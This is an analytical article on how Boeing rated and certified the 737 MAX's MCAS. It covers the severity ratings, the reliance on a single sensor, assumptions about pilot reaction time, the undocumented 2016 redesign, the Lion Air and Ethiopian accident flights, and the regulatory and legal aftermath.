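The FAA did not examine MCAS as a new function, so much depended on how severe Boeing judged its failure to be. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in ordinary flight "major", two steps below catastrophic, which allowed a design to rely on a single sensor. It chose this rating largely because it believed pilots would notice the stabilizer moving and deal with it within a few seconds.

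### From a rating to a number of sensors

A hazard assessment starts by naming a failure, in this case "uncommanded MCAS function", which means that MCAS moves the stabilizer when it should not. Pilots and engineers then rate how severe the result would be. The rating sets the highest probability of the failure per flight hour that the FAA will accept, and the designers have to show that the failure is at least that rare. If a single sensor fails too often to meet that limit, they add another and a way of comparing the two.

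The FAA's guidance at the time dated from 1988 and had three ratings: minor, major and catastrophic. Manufacturers also followed an industry standard, ARP4761, which added "hazardous" between major and catastrophic. The definitions below come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on Lion Air Flight 610 by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators.

| Rating | Effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour |
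|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or so much work or distress that no one could rely on the crew to perform its tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion |

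(In summarizing the 1988 guidance, KNKT gives one in 10 million as the limit for "major". The guidance actually put everything between one in 100,000 and one in a billion into a single band called "improbable". When KNKT discusses MCAS it uses one in 100,000, as Boeing did.)

The fail-safe principle also requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic. A function whose failure would bring down the aircraft could therefore never depend on one vane. Boeing had not rated the failure catastrophic, so the rule did not stop the company from relying on one.

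The rating also determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. Only hazardous and catastrophic failures required a failure modes and effects analysis and a fault tree, so Boeing did not prepare a specific fault tree for unwanted MCAS activation. KNKT argues that these analyses could have identified the vane as a single point of failure. But Boeing already knew that one bad vane could trigger MCAS repeatedly, according to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a technical critique by Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics engineer. The analyses would have given Boeing a probability to compare with the limit, which might have been harder to ignore.

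Whether engineers rate a failure as major or hazardous depends largely on how well they expect the crew to cope. Two engineers could therefore agree on everything the stabilizer would do and still choose different ratings.

### The ratings of 2012 and 2016

Boeing first rated MCAS failures in late 2012, with pilots in a full-motion engineering simulator. The pilots dealt with an unwanted activation up to the system's limit, which was 0.6 degrees at the time, and a three-second runaway of the stabilizer. Some runs began in a wind-up turn and others in level flight. Boeing rated both failures "major".

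After the March 2016 redesign, Boeing reviewed the ratings. It rated a full 2.5-degree stabilizer movement at low speed as only minor. It considered high speed more dangerous, and because the limit there had hardly changed, it kept the overall rating of major. Boeing's engineers decided that pilots did not need to fly the simulator again to assess a three-second runaway at low speed, because the stabilizer would not reach its new limit in that time.

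That last argument depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within three seconds. MCAS moves the stabilizer only 0.81 degrees in that time, so most of the increase in the limit would matter only if pilots took longer to react.

KNKT contradicts itself on whether pilots ever flew the full low-speed movement in the simulator. KNKT writes in its factual account that Boeing evaluated the movement in the simulator and rated it minor. In its analysis, KNKT finds that Boeing simulated only the high-speed limit and never let the stabilizer move the full 2.5 degrees. If the analysis is correct, the low-speed rating was an engineering judgment that no pilot had tested.

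Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation major in the normal flight envelope and hazardous in the operational flight envelope, according to an NTSB specialist's report that KNKT appended to its own and Satcom Guru quotes. The normal envelope covers the speeds and angles of attack of routine flying, with enough margin to bank about 40 degrees. The operational envelope extends from there to the point where the stall warning begins. Accounts of the case differ on which rating Boeing gave. The NTSB gave only the major rating in its 2019 safety recommendation report, and most later accounts repeat it.

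### Credit for rare flight conditions

The hazardous rating should have led to a second sensor, since a hazardous failure has to be a hundred times rarer than a major one. Boeing avoided this by taking credit for how seldom airliners leave the normal envelope. The FAA's flight test guide puts the probability of being in the operational envelope at one in 1,000. Boeing multiplied this by the probability that MCAS would fail:

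1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

With the credit, MCAS could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the hazardous limit. That is ten times as often as the major rating allowed, so any design that met the major limit in the normal envelope automatically met the hazardous limit in the operational one. Boeing told investigators that this was consistent with FAA regulations and its own process.

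The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed. The panel believed the FAA had meant the one-in-1,000 figure for choosing which handling tests to fly, and it noted that using the figure in a system safety assessment was not standard industry practice.

Lemme accepts the credit for a device that fails to work when needed, but not for one that acts when it shouldn't. D. P. Davies makes the same distinction in *Handling the Big Jets*, a textbook first published in 1967, when he discusses stick pushers, which force the nose down in a stall. If an aircraft stalls once in 100,000 flights and the pusher fails to work one time in 100, both happen together once in 10 million flights, which Davies considered acceptable. For a pusher that activates by mistake and causes a severe upset, he required the same rate of one in 10 million, with no allowance for how rarely aircraft stall.

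Multiplying the two probabilities is also valid only if the events are independent. A reader commenting on Lemme's article pointed out that an MCAS failure can push an aircraft out of the normal envelope. And a vane that breaks on takeoff usually stays broken, so the fault will still be there if the aircraft leaves the envelope later in the flight. Boeing therefore took too much credit by using one in 1,000, even if giving credit for rare conditions is sound in general.

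### An illustrative calculation

Whether a single vane meets these limits depends on how often it falsely reads high. The table illustrates this with three estimates of that rate and is not Boeing's own calculation.

Boeing's air data assessment allowed for one misleading reading in 100,000 hours, according to Satcom Guru. KNKT estimated one vane failure in a million hours, based on one failure among about 250 aircraft that had each flown about 2,000 hours with two vanes. KNKT also reported 25 stall-warning activations, mostly from vane failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on the 737. That gives a third estimate of about one in 10 million hours, or one in 20 million for the one vane that MCAS is using.

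| False high readings per flight hour | Major | Hazardous | Hazardous, with the 1-in-1,000 credit | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Just meets the limit | 100 times too frequent | Meets the limit | 10,000 times too frequent |
| 1 in 1 million | Meets the limit | 10 times too frequent | Meets the limit | 1,000 times too frequent |
| 1 in 20 million | Meets the limit | Meets the limit | Meets the limit | 50 times too frequent |

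At the failure rate Boeing allowed for, a single vane is reliable enough if an MCAS failure is rated major, but it fails a hundred times too often if the rating is hazardous. With the credit, it meets the hazardous limit too. Judging by the 737's service record, a single vane might have met that limit even without the credit, though the record leaves out any false readings that nobody reported. A single vane is not reliable enough for a catastrophic rating under any of the estimates, and the fail-safe principle would have ruled it out anyway.

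Two vanes that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, assuming that nothing damages both, such as a flock of birds or a repeated maintenance error. This low rate is why comparing two sensors was such an effective protection, and the aircraft already had both vanes.

### The pilot who took more than 10 seconds

Boeing had some evidence against its assumption about pilots before it settled the design. In the November 2012 simulator test, a reaction time of more than 10 seconds proved catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The committee counts the finding among the information Boeing withheld from the FAA.

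One slow pilot in a simulator is poor evidence of how often airline crews would be slow. But the single-sensor design was safe only if slow crews were rare. If a vane falsely reads high once in 100,000 hours and a slow response always causes a crash, no more than one crew in 10,000 can be slow if such crashes are to be kept to one in a billion hours. At the most favorable rate in the table, one false reading in 20 million hours, the limit is one crew in 50.

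Manufacturers do not normally make this calculation. KNKT notes that they leave human error out of the probability analysis, even though they often rely on the crew to contain a failure. In effect, they assume the crew is perfectly reliable, although even one of Boeing's own test pilots had been slow to respond.

### Where the reaction times came from

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots. They would readily recognize an unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure. They would not need exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately trim away any extra force on the column. Finally, they would follow their memorized emergency procedures. Boeing used the same assumptions on all its aircraft, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

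The timing came from FAA guidance on testing automatic systems. A test pilot should allow at least one second to recognize a failure and, in a climb or in cruise, wait at least three more before starting to recover, so that the test isn't too easy. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers had designed aircraft on the assumption that real crews would start to recover within those four seconds, even though the guidance set them as a minimum delay for tests.

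The panel found that the 3 seconds dated back decades and cited guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It doubted that pilots still monitor automation so closely, now that the equipment is more reliable. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and the industry had already found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and they said that the existing qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory".

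Still, the assumption that pilots would react within three seconds had worked well for a long time. Lemme explains that on Boeing airliners since the 707, pulling back on the column had been enough to stop the stabilizer, and three seconds was a reasonable allowance for an instinctive pull. With MCAS, the pilot also had to press the trim switches, but Boeing kept the same reaction time. Boeing also tested how the aircraft handled out of trim after the stabilizer had moved for three seconds at the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, although MCAS moved it at 0.27.

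If the movement continued, Boeing expected the crew to recognize a runaway stabilizer. The checklist for this tells pilots to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, flip the cutout switches and trim by hand. KNKT points out that a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS paused each time the pilot trimmed. A crew that had never heard of MCAS may have thought the trimming was working. The training for pilots moving to the MAX from earlier 737s also left out the procedure, so they had to remember it from their previous training.

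### The alarms that the tests left out

In the simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer directly, at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, but they did not experience the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. On a real flight, the false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also corrupts the airspeed and altitude shown on one side of the cockpit, and the crew gets warnings that the two sides disagree.

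Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test how pilots responded to unwanted MCAS activation, whatever caused it. This would be sensible if the cause had no other effects, but a false vane reading, the most obvious cause, was certain to have several. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment covered how the activation and those other effects together would affect a crew.

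Boeing's division of the safety work made this easier to miss. According to Satcom Guru, Boeing assessed the air data system, the flight control computers and the stabilizer trim separately. The air data assessment allowed for a misleading vane but left it to the systems that used the reading to handle the error. In the flight control assessment, Boeing's engineers trusted any reading marked as valid. They rated one hazard catastrophic, an automatic-flight malfunction that put the aircraft on an unsafe path at low altitude, and they listed a false MCAS signal as a possible cause. But they put the probability of faulty inputs producing such a signal below one in a billion. Lemme believes they had counted only errors arising inside the computer.

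Boeing also found a mistake in the air data assessment. In 2019 it told the NTSB that one of its fault trees required both a bad vane and another fault to produce a wrong reading, when a bad vane alone was enough.

Lemme argues that false airspeed and altitude readings are a major failure, that a false stall warning is another, and that the two together are hazardous even without MCAS. The FAA has no formula for adding these ratings. But the definition of hazardous depends on whether the crew can still do its work accurately, and a crew has to deal with all the effects of a failure at once.

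### What three crews did

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610 had nearly the same failure on its previous flight, with different pilots. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced its left vane with one that read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening as Flight 043. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, about 59 degrees higher than the right vane's.

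| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the first MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| First opposing electric trim | After the movement ended | About 10 seconds after it began | About 12 seconds after it began |
| Cutout switches | Used after about 3 minutes 40 seconds | Not used | Used after the second activation, with the aircraft still out of trim |
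| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed | Crashed |

On both Lion Air flights, the captain pulled back on the column within about three seconds, much as Boeing had assumed. Using the trim switches would have stopped MCAS at once, but on all three flights it ran for 9 or 10 seconds before the crew first used them. That was closer to the slow test pilot's reaction time in 2012 than to the typical 4 seconds. KNKT thought the delay understandable, because the pilots were responding to a heavy column and pulling back was natural.

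On Flight 043, MCAS activated 12 times before the captain used the cutout switches. When he turned the electric trim back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the trim off again. The pilots flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

The next morning, the captain of Flight 610 countered MCAS repeatedly and kept control. He then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed too little each time, and the stabilizer moved further and further nose-down. The flight recorder registered a force of 103 pounds on the column, above the FAA's 75-pound limit for a short two-handed pull. The stick shaker had been rattling since takeoff, and KNKT thinks the noise may have kept the pilots from hearing the trim wheel turn.

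KNKT later had pilots fly the MCAS failure in a simulator, with the failure's other effects included. Pilots needed significant force to hold the aircraft level after one full movement of the stabilizer. After a second, with no trim to correct either movement, one participant called the column "too heavy".

The Ethiopian pilots had more information, because after the Lion Air crash the FAA had ordered that the flight manual tell crews to use the cutout switches. They used the switches, but the nose was still trimmed too far down, and they had to keep pulling back. With the electric trim off, they had only the hand wheel to correct the trim, and it gets harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and the stabilizer moves further out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the electric trim back on.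 Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the aircraft pitched down.

According to the FAA's order, crews "can" use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before flipping the switches. Lemme thinks the word should have been "should" instead of "can". Boeing's rating depended on pilots trimming fully after every activation, but the instructions issued after the first crash presented this as optional.

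### What the NTSB recommended

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to review every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted control movement, taking into account all the alerts a crew might face, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It wanted manufacturers to do the same for every other airliner type certified in the United States, and the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots and to write them into its regulations and guidance. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for cockpit tools that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and then to require their installation.

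The recommendations went well beyond MCAS because Boeing had largely followed accepted practice. If the FAA had corrected only the MCAS rating, the same assumptions would have remained in other safety assessments. The manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) still listed assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among the main topics for its own recommendations.

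Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that the crews had not responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. He added that the report did not analyze the pilots' actions. The investigators later disagreed about those actions.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report on Flight 302 in December 2022. They concluded that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading. *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia's final report* (Hamilton, 2022), an article in the trade publication Leeham News, describes the critique the NTSB published on 27 December. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures then in force. It wanted the cause to include the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and their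 failure to manage the engines' thrust.

The two agencies also disagreed about the vane. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB believed a bird had probably struck the vane.

In January 2023, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, largely agreed with the NTSB about the crew's actions. It emphasized the period before MCAS first activated, when the pilots did not carry out the checklist for unreliable airspeed and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. The BEA also thought the pilots had trimmed too little and let the aircraft fly too fast.

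Both main parties had some interest in the outcome. The Ethiopian state owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft, although the NTSB had already criticized Boeing's assumptions in 2019. The American and French argument about how the crew flew the aircraft is persuasive. Excess speed made the hand wheel harder to turn, and the crew had received guidance that the Lion Air pilots never had.

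But this does little to defend the "major" rating. Boeing had to show that ordinary crews would reliably cope with the failure, not just that a good crew could survive it. The Ethiopian pilots would have had to control their speed and fully trim the aircraft before using the cutout switches, while the stick shaker rattled and their instruments disagreed. A failure that requires all this in the first minutes of a flight fits the definition of "hazardous" better than that of "major".

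## How the 2016 redesign passed without a full reassessment

In 2015 and 2016, Boeing engineers asked about MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor, false readings from that sensor, and repeated activation of the system. Investigators criticized all three after the crashes. None of the engineers' questions led Boeing to protect MCAS against a faulty sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about these discussions, although no regulation specifically required it to.

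### The approval of 30 March 2016

On 17 December 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or did some checking. As an Authorized Representative, the engineer had a duty to the FAA as well as to Boeing. MCAS did no such checking, and Boeing added none before certification.

At the time, though, MCAS still needed a high G-force to activate, so a faulty vane alone would not have triggered it in ordinary flight. A colleague could therefore have given a fairly reassuring answer, but that answer would have been wrong by April.

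The program's leaders met on the morning of 30 March 2016 in Everett, Washington, where engineers presented a plan titled "737 MAX / Stall Characteristics – Mitigation". Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a flight-control configuration to correct the aircraft's basic behavior near a stall. They also approved the update to MCAS as part of the solution to this handling problem.

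Teal told the committee's staff in May 2020 that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Neither he nor Leverkuhn knew about the test pilot who had taken more than 10 seconds to react. Teal was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification, but the engineers reported to the heads of their own disciplines. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me", he said. The staff believe this arrangement weakened oversight and accountability.

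In Teal's defense, no one can know every input to every function on an aircraft with 201 listed changes. A chief engineer depends on others to tell him about the dangerous ones, and they judge danger partly by the severity ratings. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure "major", so relying on a single sensor met the company's rules, and no one had an obvious reason to raise it. The leaders' approval therefore did little to check the engineers' judgment.

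### The June flight test

On 13 June 2016 a Boeing test pilot was flying a low-speed maneuver when MCAS countered his attempts to trim. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor studied the flight data and wrote that the "ratchiness" of MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate. The engineer recommended treating this as a "squawk", a reported problem that Boeing tracks until someone resolves it, and one of the test pilots filed the report. The original MCAS would probably have stayed off in such slow flight because of its G-force condition, so the test had exposed a side effect of the redesign less than three months after its approval.

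Two days later an engineer asked what would happen if the angle of attack or Mach number was faulty. A colleague replied that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately". On both accident flights MCAS kept acting on false readings. The colleague may have meant readings that the computers had flagged as invalid, but a damaged or miscalibrated vane can send a false reading that looks valid.

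On 16 June another engineer asked whether the trim problem was a safety issue or a certification issue. A colleague who replied on 20 June did not think it was about safety, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. This is broadly what happened on Lion Air Flight 610.

At a meeting on 22 June, participants decided to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS activated, which they called an "easy fix". According to the minutes, MCAS had been removing whatever trim the pilot put in at 1.13 times the stalling speed. Boeing's pilots had to fly at that speed to demonstrate compliance. An aircraft at that speed is flying slowly but is still under control. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the wing needs roughly 78 percent (1/1.13²) of its maximum angle of attack to hold the aircraft up.

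The fix made sense for a working vane but offered little protection against a broken one, which can produce a reading far above any practical threshold. This happened on both accident flights.

The group at the June meeting discussed a vane or Mach reading that failed high and set off MCAS. It concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting and that "MCAS is small in comparison". It took this as a reason to worry less, and saw no need for a redesign. But the other reactions made an MCAS failure more dangerous, because a crew distracted by the stick shaker is less likely to notice the stabilizer moving. The NTSB later criticized Boeing for not testing these effects together.

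The minutes also recorded "no real requirement violation". Yet Boeing's requirement sheet of 30 March stated that MCAS must not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" or interfere with recovery from a dive. Countering a pilot's trim until the aircraft oscillates looks like such an interaction. John Hamilton, by then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, acknowledged at the October 2019 hearing that MCAS had caused a dive from which the crews could not recover.

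The meeting summary described all the changes as "minimal / low collateral damage" and concluded that they needed no further flight testing. Boeing issued the next revision of the requirements on 5 July.

Boeing has defended the decision, telling the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered whether a faulty sensor could cause repeated activation and had decided that crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The emails support Boeing's claim that staff considered the problem. But the minutes contain only a few lines on sensor failure, and the group's reasoning relied on an assumption about crews that no one had tested with all the alarms sounding.

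The reasoning was also hard for anyone outside the group to find. On 17 December 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation defending MCAS. On one slide, Boeing traced its judgment that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation to an email of 22 June 2016 summarizing a pilot meeting. Boeing acknowledged on the slide that this judgment was "not documented in formal certification" records. Gates reports in the *Seattle Times* article *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* that several slides in the presentation carried the conclusion "No process violation or non-compliance".

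### The safety analysis that stopped at Revision C

The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared Boeing's safety analysis with successive versions of the MCAS software requirements. Revision C contained only high-speed values, as on the tanker. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing's requirement sheets lettered C, D and E date from October 2015, March 2016 and July 2016, respectively. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C, so the last analysis it found predates the redesign.

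Boeing had told the NTSB that it reviewed the hazard ratings after the March 2016 change. The two accounts are compatible if Boeing reviewed the ratings but did not add the result to the system safety assessment. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it decided that the low-speed values did not require a revised assessment.

To save work, engineers often analyze the worst case and let it stand for milder ones. This method depends on identifying the worst case correctly, and Boeing had judged that a failure at low speed would be milder, assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. The method also compares only how severe failures would be, so it did not account for the redesign having greatly increased the number of situations in which a failure could happen.

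For a rough estimate, suppose that in one of every 1,000 flight hours, an airliner experiences the G-force that the original MCAS required. This is the figure that the FAA's flight test guide gives for the operational envelope. Removing the G-force condition would then make a false reading about 1,000 times as likely to activate MCAS, even if each activation was no worse than before.

Boeing used the same shortcut in its analysis of single and multiple failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack system, it examined only the loss of one vane combined with a false reading from the other. That combination was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The panel found that this had hidden the danger of a single false reading. Two simultaneous vane failures are worse than one but far rarer, and the aircraft had no protection against the more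 likely single failure.

The table shows what became of the main documents after the redesign.

| Document | Did Boeing update it for low-speed MCAS? | Did the FAA receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS requirement sheets | Yes | Boeing found no record of sending them |
| Hazard ratings | Reviewed and left at "major" | In summary |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | No | Yes |
| System safety assessment | No | Yes |
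| Certification plans | No | Yes |
| Single and multiple failure analysis | No; Boeing had not updated it for MCAS at all | No, it was an internal document |

Boeing recorded the new limit of 2.5 degrees in sheets that it apparently did not share outside the company. The certification plans and the preliminary assessment still left out the low-speed function. At least four Authorized Representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the sheets. When the committee's staff asked Teal whose job it would have been to tell the FAA about a change to MCAS, he answered that "the certification plans would have to be updated".

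Boeing had time to reassess the change, because the formal safety assessments reached the FAA eight and ten months after the approval. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review heard that Boeing's hazard assessments tended to document an existing design when they should have helped shape it. Engineers who treat an assessment as a record have little reason to reopen it for a change they consider harmless.

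The FAA's rules did not clearly require Boeing to do more. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA office that oversees Boeing drafted a review of how the company had certified MCAS. The review found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no "noncompliances", and the FAA never finalized it. Members of the panel recommended requiring manufacturers to point out every functional change as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard rating. Otherwise, a low rating could excuse a manufacturer from reporting the change that made the rating wrong.

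An updated assessment might still have passed, because a single vane met the requirement if the rating stayed at "major" and the assumptions about pilots stayed the same. But the update would have shown the new limit, the low-speed role and the single sensor to people who had not taken part in the June discussions. It would also have given Boeing's own safety engineers a reason to recalculate.

### A change in what MCAS was for

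The redesign also gave MCAS a second purpose: helping the aircraft meet the rules on stalls, in addition to those on how the controls feel. This change might have brought MCAS under stricter guidance.

When an airliner stalls, it should make the stall unmistakable to the pilot, for example by dropping its nose in a way the pilot cannot easily stop. Some aircraft do this naturally, and others need a device called a stall identification system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined Boeing's test data and thought the MAX's nose drop, with flaps and landing gear up, probably came from MCAS moving the stabilizer. During these tests, Boeing's pilots stopped pulling back on the control column once another system made it harder to pull. The FAA had accepted this technique, but the panel doubted that the pilots had pulled hard enough to show whether a pilot could have stopped the nose from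 dropping.

FAA guidance did not allow a single failure to set off a stall identification system by mistake, and one bad vane could set off MCAS. The panel said only that MCAS might be part of such a system and asked the FAA to investigate, because the answer depended on how the aircraft would stall without help from software. The guidance still offered a way to question the single sensor without first settling how quickly pilots react. To use it, someone would have had to notice that MCAS had acquired a new purpose, and the unrevised certification plans did not mention its role in complying with the stall rules.

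### What the FAA's pilots and engineers saw

Boeing planned to show the redesign to the FAA. The 30 March presentation included an "FAA Communication Plan", under which pilots from both organizations would try the new software in an engineering simulator around 13 June and fly it around 11 July. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speed. It added that FAA personnel had observed the expanded function during certification flights.

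The committee's staff accept that some of Boeing's communications with the FAA mentioned the new operating range, so Boeing did not conceal the redesign from the whole agency. But according to the plan, the July flights were meant to test "maneuver procedures and stall characteristics". In such a test, a working MCAS makes the aircraft handle better. A pilot could fly many of these maneuvers without learning that one vane controlled MCAS, or what MCAS would do if that vane stuck at a high reading.

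FAA engineers had to rely on documents to learn about failures. Boeing gave them a summary of the hazard assessment and kept the detailed analysis, including important assumptions, in its internal sheets. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA received even this summary only at type inspection authorization, when it clears an aircraft for official certification flight tests. The panel concluded that this was much too late for the FAA to influence the design of MCAS.

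A different part of the agency, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which runs the Flight Standardization Board, set pilot training. The panel found that the certification staff had not told this group enough about MCAS for it to understand how the function could affect airline crews. The board had so little information that it probably could not tell anything was missing. As a result, one part of the FAA could watch the expanded MCAS in flight while another made decisions based on a description of the earlier version.

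### The crew manual

The leadership meeting on 30 March began at 8:00 am. At 11:16 am Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group. Forkner, whose team dealt with manuals and training, asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He assured the official that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

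The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone had coordinated the two events, though the timing looks suspicious. Its staff could not interview Forkner or establish whether he knew about the redesign when he wrote the email. Leverkuhn said he had not been aware of the request. Teal answered "I don't recall" to four questions about it. Both thought someone should have told Forkner's team about the new design, but neither was certain anyone had.

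Forkner's description resembled one that Boeing had used for years. In July 2014 he and a colleague gave Southwest Airlines a 75-page presentation on training for the MAX, with two slides on MCAS. According to the slides, MCAS operated near a stall, was not active in normal operation and caused a small amount of trim-wheel movement. This was a reasonable account at the time, when MCAS was limited to 0.6 degrees.

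The description was still partly right after the redesign, because with a working vane MCAS acted only at a high angle of attack, which airline pilots seldom reach. But with a faulty vane, it could now activate in an ordinary climb, so a description of its intended behavior was a poor guide to what pilots needed to know.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the manual was meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft "rather than try to educate them on the system details". Manuals have to leave things out, and a crew in trouble needs a clear procedure more than an explanation of how the system works. But Boeing was relying on pilots to stop MCAS if it malfunctioned. Its employees had also noted in 2013 that mentioning new functions would add to the cost of manuals and training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered information about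 how MCAS worked and could fail "critical for pilot knowledge".

The panel also found that Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual without a formal process for getting every discipline to agree. In such a process, a safety engineer might have objected that the hazard rating depended on pilots, who would no longer know the function existed. Forkner needed only the training official's agreement. The FAA does not formally approve the crew operations manual, although it approves a separate, shorter flight manual.

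Most MAX pilots learned about MCAS after the Lion Air crash. On 10 November 2018, twelve days after the accident, Boeing sent airlines a message describing it. In a January 2019 letter to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, Boeing still maintained that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material were valid. It argued that the difference between the two aircraft did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities, or flight safety. Hamilton told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing now understood that pilots wanted more information and would add it to the manuals.

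### The training decision and Forkner's messages

The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots moving between related aircraft. At Level A they may only have to read a bulletin or some highlighted pages, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Level B covers differences in systems, controls and displays that involve only "minor procedural differences". Teal called Level B a "design objective" of the MAX, and in his 2013 list of open issues he set a limit of 16 hours. The engineers were thus designing to meet a training level that the FAA was supposed to determine from the finished aircraft.

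Whether MCAS fitted Level B depended on which of its effects the board considered. In normal operation it required nothing of the pilots. If it malfunctioned, they had to recognize the problem amid other alarms, fully counter it with trim and then use the cutout switches. It would be hard to call that a minor difference in procedure, especially since pulling back on the column no longer stopped the stabilizer as it had on earlier 737s.

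On 15 November 2016, Forkner exchanged instant messages with a fellow technical pilot. He wrote that MCAS was now active at speeds as low as Mach 0.2 and was "running rampant" in the simulator, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The messages became public in October 2019. Boeing said it regretted the concern they had caused and the lack of an opportunity for "meaningful explanation" (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). It added that the work on training requirements had taken years and involved many people at both Boeing and the FAA. Forkner's lawyer said that the simulator had not been working properly and that Forkner had not lied.

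The word "unknowingly" helps Forkner because it suggests that he did not know about the low-speed redesign in March, when he asked to take MCAS out of the manual. If so, more than seven months after its leaders approved the change, Boeing had still not told the person who described the aircraft to the FAA's training officials.

On 17 January 2017 Forkner emailed the FAA again to ask it to remove MCAS from the tables listing the differences between the NG and the MAX. Judging from his messages, he had reason by then to think his earlier description was out of date. He may have attributed the behavior to a faulty simulator or chosen not to reopen a settled question. The FAA's board approved Level B training, and its 2017 report on the MAX did not mention MCAS.

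### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge as long as the company keeps certain promises. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged.

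The charge was narrower than the failures the accident investigators described. It concerned what the FAA's training officials had been led to believe, not the decision to rely on one sensor or to leave the safety assessment unrevised. The Fifth Circuit's summary of the facts attributes the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. That was part of the problem, but the Ethiopian crew had received guidance after the first crash and still could not recover.

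Prosecutors also charged Forkner, the only individual to face trial over the MAX. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of wire fraud. The acquittal did not undo Boeing's admission, and it leaves open whether the FAA's training officials received false information without anyone intending to deceive them.

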